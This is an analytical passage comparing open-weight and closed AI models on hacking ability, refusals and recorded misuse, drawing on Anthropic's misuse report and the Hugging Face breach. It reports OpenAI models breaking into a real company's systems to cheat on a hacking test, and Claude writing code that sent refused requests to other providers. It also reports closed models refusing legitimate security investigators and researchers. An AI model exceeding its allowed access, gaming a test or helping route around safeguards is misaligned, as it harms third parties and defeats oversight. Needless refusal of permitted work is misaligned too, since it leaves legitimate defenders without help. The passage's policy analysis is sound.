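Restricting a model keeps an ability from the general public only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one index. Its *Open-weight models* reports that, as of 29 May, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models were about seven months behind.

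The lag in dangerous skills may differ from the average, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of models on 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others requiring deep expertise, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), separately assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June.

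| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

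The two agencies agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes the four-month figure more believable. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. The network results are weaker evidence because AISI used fewer networks than short tasks, and nobody was defending the networks.

These results do not show how soon open models will catch up with the best closed ones. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concludes that public results do not prove GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos. In one security contest GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while a version of Claude Opus supported by specialised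 software solved 35.

A lower price partly makes up for lower ability. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. As with Aum Shinrikyo's repeated attempts, the extra tries help only if failures are partly due to chance.

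AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Four months is not long for this. At the baseline speeds in Commey's model, a four-month head start succeeds only about half the time.

The lag could also shrink suddenly. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, according to The Wire China, it had taken first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of programming. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot says the model still trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as the Llama model that needed eight expensive processors in early 2025, so few individuals could run it at home.

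### When a weaker model is more useful to an attacker

An attacker benefits only from what a model will do, so a model a few months behind may be more dangerous than a better one that refuses. The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind and refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

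Suppose a closed model could complete 80% of an attacker's tasks but refuses 95% of them, while an open model could complete 60% and refuses none. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the attacker completes 4% of the tasks with the closed model and 60% with the open one.

CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 was milder. The model helped with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. A user with the weights can remove such safeguards, so better default behaviour mainly deters casual misuse. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia, which both campaign for open weights, concede in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once customers have the weights.

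SaferAI's result also illustrates a disadvantage of closed models. Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's researchers too, although they had a legitimate reason to test it.

### Why recorded misuse mostly involves closed models

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) by RUSI, a London defence think tank. Criminals might be expected to prefer open models if these are nearly as capable and much more compliant. RUSI cites a Google report on criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, Anthropic's analysis of data theft and malicious software, and OpenAI's action against a scam network in Cambodia.

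All three reports came from companies that run closed models, which can search their customers' activity for misuse. Nobody has comparable records for open models that people run on their own machines. Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and 200 run open models on their own machines. If providers catch 30% of the first group and investigators discover 2% of the second, the public record will contain 30 cases involving closed models and four involving open ones. Closed models would account for 88% of recorded misuse but only a third of actual misuse.

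The real bias may be smaller, because many criminals may choose closed models, which are more capable and need no special hardware. RUSI also describes routine criminal use of strong open models as still to come. The recorded cases cannot show which explanation matters more, so they are weak evidence that open weights are safe.

An attack in July 2026 shows how hard it can be for a victim to find out what kind of model was used. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI then announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. It could connect the attack to its models because it had noticed the unusual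 activity. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model, no company would have had records to check.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of serious misuse. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It reported banning 11.4 million, almost eight times as many, in the first half of 2026. One operator can open thousands of accounts, and Anthropic also bans people for using its models from countries it does not serve. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a few very large networks of fake accounts.

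### What Anthropic saw and what it stopped

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives a much more detailed account of misuse. It includes five cases in which people used Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no company had published such evidence before. It described the people involved as working scientists and did not accuse them of intending harm. The table combines the two cases about toxins.

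| Work | What the safeguards did | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests, which led investigators to a service that resold access to dozens of scientists | The operator regained access within days and sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| Several weeks of planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher got limited help, mostly clerical |
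| A grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus | Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Two research programmes on toxins | Allowed most of the work | The researchers continued until Anthropic banned them for connecting from unsupported countries |

The first case is the clearest example of a provider acting in ways that the publisher of a downloadable model cannot. Anthropic found the reselling service through a single blocked request, then banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network and warned governments and other AI companies. But the ban achieved little, because the virus research continued and Claude later helped to edit papers or reports from it. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent refused requests elsewhere, because the operator had described the task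 as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

The toxin cases had a different cause. Anthropic had designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts studying new compounds that might become painkillers. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably detect an expert's intentions from the request, and that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only to users whose identity and institution the company has checked.

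Anthropic also could not see everything its customers did. The reselling service in the first case used an option under which the provider keeps no record of what customers write. In a separate case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks. A Chinese defence researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not see it. Controlled access therefore does not provide complete surveillance, and some arrangements that protect legitimate customers' privacy also protect people who misuse the model.

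To put the five cases in proportion, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases suggest that state-supported researchers wanted Anthropic's models enough to get around its restrictions repeatedly. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat.

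Anthropic sells controlled access, so it benefits if people believe that monitoring works. It also withheld the names of the institutions, which prevents outsiders from checking its account. Its admissions that banned users came back and that Claude helped them are more credible, because they make its safeguards look worse.

These scientists already had training, laboratories and official support, so Claude may have added little to their abilities, even where their work was dangerous. The cases provide almost no evidence about unskilled people with violent intentions, who worry biosecurity experts for different reasons.

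### How Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the clearest example of restrictions obstructing a defender. Its security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first sent the log to closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

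The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which avoided sending stolen credentials to another company. It used the model to work out the sequence of events, identify the passwords and keys that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company said this took hours instead of the usual days. In comments quoted by SC Media, it advised others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident".

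This supports the argument that open weights help defenders, since Hugging Face used an open model to complete a task that closed models had refused. OpenAI's account agrees that Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with open models when the two companies made contact. However, the time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the company had more expertise in running such models than most victims would. A hospital without AI engineers, for example, could also have downloaded GLM-5.2 but might have got nothing useful from it.

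Providers could also reduce the problem without releasing weights. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security workers apply for looser restrictions. This would help a company that applied before an attack, but would be less useful to one that discovered the restriction while intruders were in its systems. Companies would also still have to send secret data to an outside provider.

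The case is limited evidence about catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's models broke in to cheat on a test, so nobody had set out to harm Hugging Face. The model used in the investigation sped it up after the attack was under way, but a faster investigation would help far less against an attack that kills people in its first hours.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Days after the attack became public, technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Twenty-five companies had signed it when Nvidia's chief executive shared it on 24 July, according to Lichtenberg (2026). By 2 August the number was 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

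The signatories mostly make an economic case. They argue that open weights let small companies build on advanced models, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, they accept that nobody can recall a published model and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

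The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both security arguments, since a closed developer's own models caused the damage and an open model helped repair it. But the letter contains no measurements, and its only example of an attack is in computer security. It does not discuss biology, where defense is much harder.

Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and other signatories host them or build products on them. Money explains Google and OpenAI's support less well, because both sell mostly closed models. They signed the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as opposing open models.

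Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign (Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026)). In a reply published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

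Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might make a pandemic virus quickly from common materials, while even a very fast vaccine programme would take years to protect everyone. This repeats Shevlane and Dafoe's point that publication is safer when a fix exists and can spread quickly. Neither side had data to settle whether current models already create this imbalance.

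Critics suspected that Anthropic's concern for safety was commercial. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. He also saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do, and said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to fix (SiliconANGLE (2026)). His example makes the same point as the Hugging Face case, but fixing software bugs is one of the tasks that most favour openness, and a refusal to design a virus does not deprive defenders of anything comparable.

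The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found the security concerns credible but warned that restrictions could favour large companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers, who have other ways to obtain advanced models. As in Commey's model, the second objection does not apply to unskilled attackers, who may have no other way to obtain them.

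Mandatory testing would have to include open models to address Amodei's concern, but it would not require a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently left open models out. If the purpose is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open models need review more than closed ones, since nobody can undo an open release. Testing would also need China's participation, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open models.

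### Waiting for a warning

Governments could also wait for some harm before restricting anything. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argued that governments react strongly to disasters but rarely to predictions. It expects the first serious misuse of open models to be limited, perhaps an expensive wave of hacking or a small biological attack, because AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Governments would then quickly impose restrictions.

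This depends on someone attempting an attack while the danger is still small. Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks occur at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to progress from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. There is then a 61% chance that no attack occurs that year to give a warning. The author acknowledges this problem, but expects better AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

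A warning is also less useful for open weights than for other technologies, because a government could ban new releases after a small attack, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. If the model used in that attack was capable of a much larger one, the ban would come too late. Waiting for a warning before restricting models is therefore more reasonable when the risk is hacking, where software makers can keep fixing flaws after the first attacks, than when a model might help someone start an epidemic.

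### Releasing a model to defenders first

Some developers have tried to give defenders a dangerous ability without giving it to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic has kept some models from the general public, including Claude Mythos Preview.

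Anthropic's September disclosure offers some evidence that this restriction works against attackers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, while criminals and suspected government spies used its ordinary models extensively. The difference could be due to restricted access, the Mythos models' stronger safeguards or their smaller number of users. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

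Restriction may also lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Amodei thinks distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has brought Chinese companies to within a few months of American ones. Anthropic reported that seven laboratories based in China had tried to copy its generally available models this way since its first disclosure in February, but that it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. If Amodei is right and restriction prevents distillation, keeping a model from the public delays other developers as well as attackers, and the four-month lag measured for generally available models may underestimate the lag for restricted ones.

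In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It used the time for safety tests with selected security companies, then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but probably not enough to protect many computers against it. If defenders take five months on average to put protection in place, as in Commey's baseline, a typical deployment has about a 9% chance of being ready within two weeks. The delay could still be valuable if the selected companies maintained software used by millions of people and could send out fixes automatically.

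In Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren called stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models "an unwinnable battle". He was responding to a June warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. He recommends improving security throughout government and industry instead. Uren is probably right that nobody can permanently keep these abilities from determined attackers. But a temporary delay would make the security improvements he recommends easier, so his argument does not show that restriction is useless.

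A fair measure of success would count the flaws that selected defenders had removed by the time attackers could find them with an open model, and the losses of organisations that were refused access in the meantime. Counting only the flaws that defenders find is not enough. A large software company might find thousands with Mythos Preview, but this would protect people only if it repaired them and customers installed the repairs. Small utilities and hospitals matter most when counting losses, because they are the least likely to have their own security researchers or to know that they should apply for access.

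### Whether a shared stake has made anyone less willing to cause harm

Almost all of this evidence concerns what people can do with AI and how well others can defend themselves. It provides little evidence for or against the stake argument, because tests of hacking ability do not measure willingness to cause harm. Misuse reports show the motives of some people who tried to cause harm, but not of those who might have tried if they had not benefited from AI.

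The July attack shows that American and Chinese interests overlap. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. American companies that rely on Chinese open models have a reason to want China to keep publishing them. But Z.ai cannot take back a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so it cannot influence users by threatening to withdraw it, as nuclear suppliers did with customers such as Taiwan.

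Amodei hopes for cooperation with China on safety tests, which he thinks its government might accept because an AI-assisted biological attack would endanger China too. China would have this reason to cooperate even if it received no benefits from American AI, so such an agreement would not be evidence for benefit sharing.

A provider that controls access can take its benefits away, but Anthropic's bans show that this can have little effect. The operator of the reselling service lost its accounts and was back within days. It could also send its customers' requests to other companies, so it lost very little from each ban. The customers were in countries that Anthropic does not serve, so they had no legitimate access to lose by breaking the rules. This outcome fits the condition for deterrence, since the threat of losing something easily replaced should not restrain people. But the customers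 were scientists evading a company's rules, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how someone would weigh the same loss against a plan for mass murder.

Programmes that give verified scientists access to restricted biological models could provide a better test. A provider could admit a random selection of qualified applicants, on condition that they disclose what they are working on, and put the others on a waiting list. It could then check whether the admitted scientists were less likely to use resellers or conceal their research. The trial would measure compliance with safety rules rather than the will to cause a catastrophe, but random selection would separate the effect of having something to lose from existing differences between people who get access and people who do not, which the surveys of Russian weapons scientists could not do.
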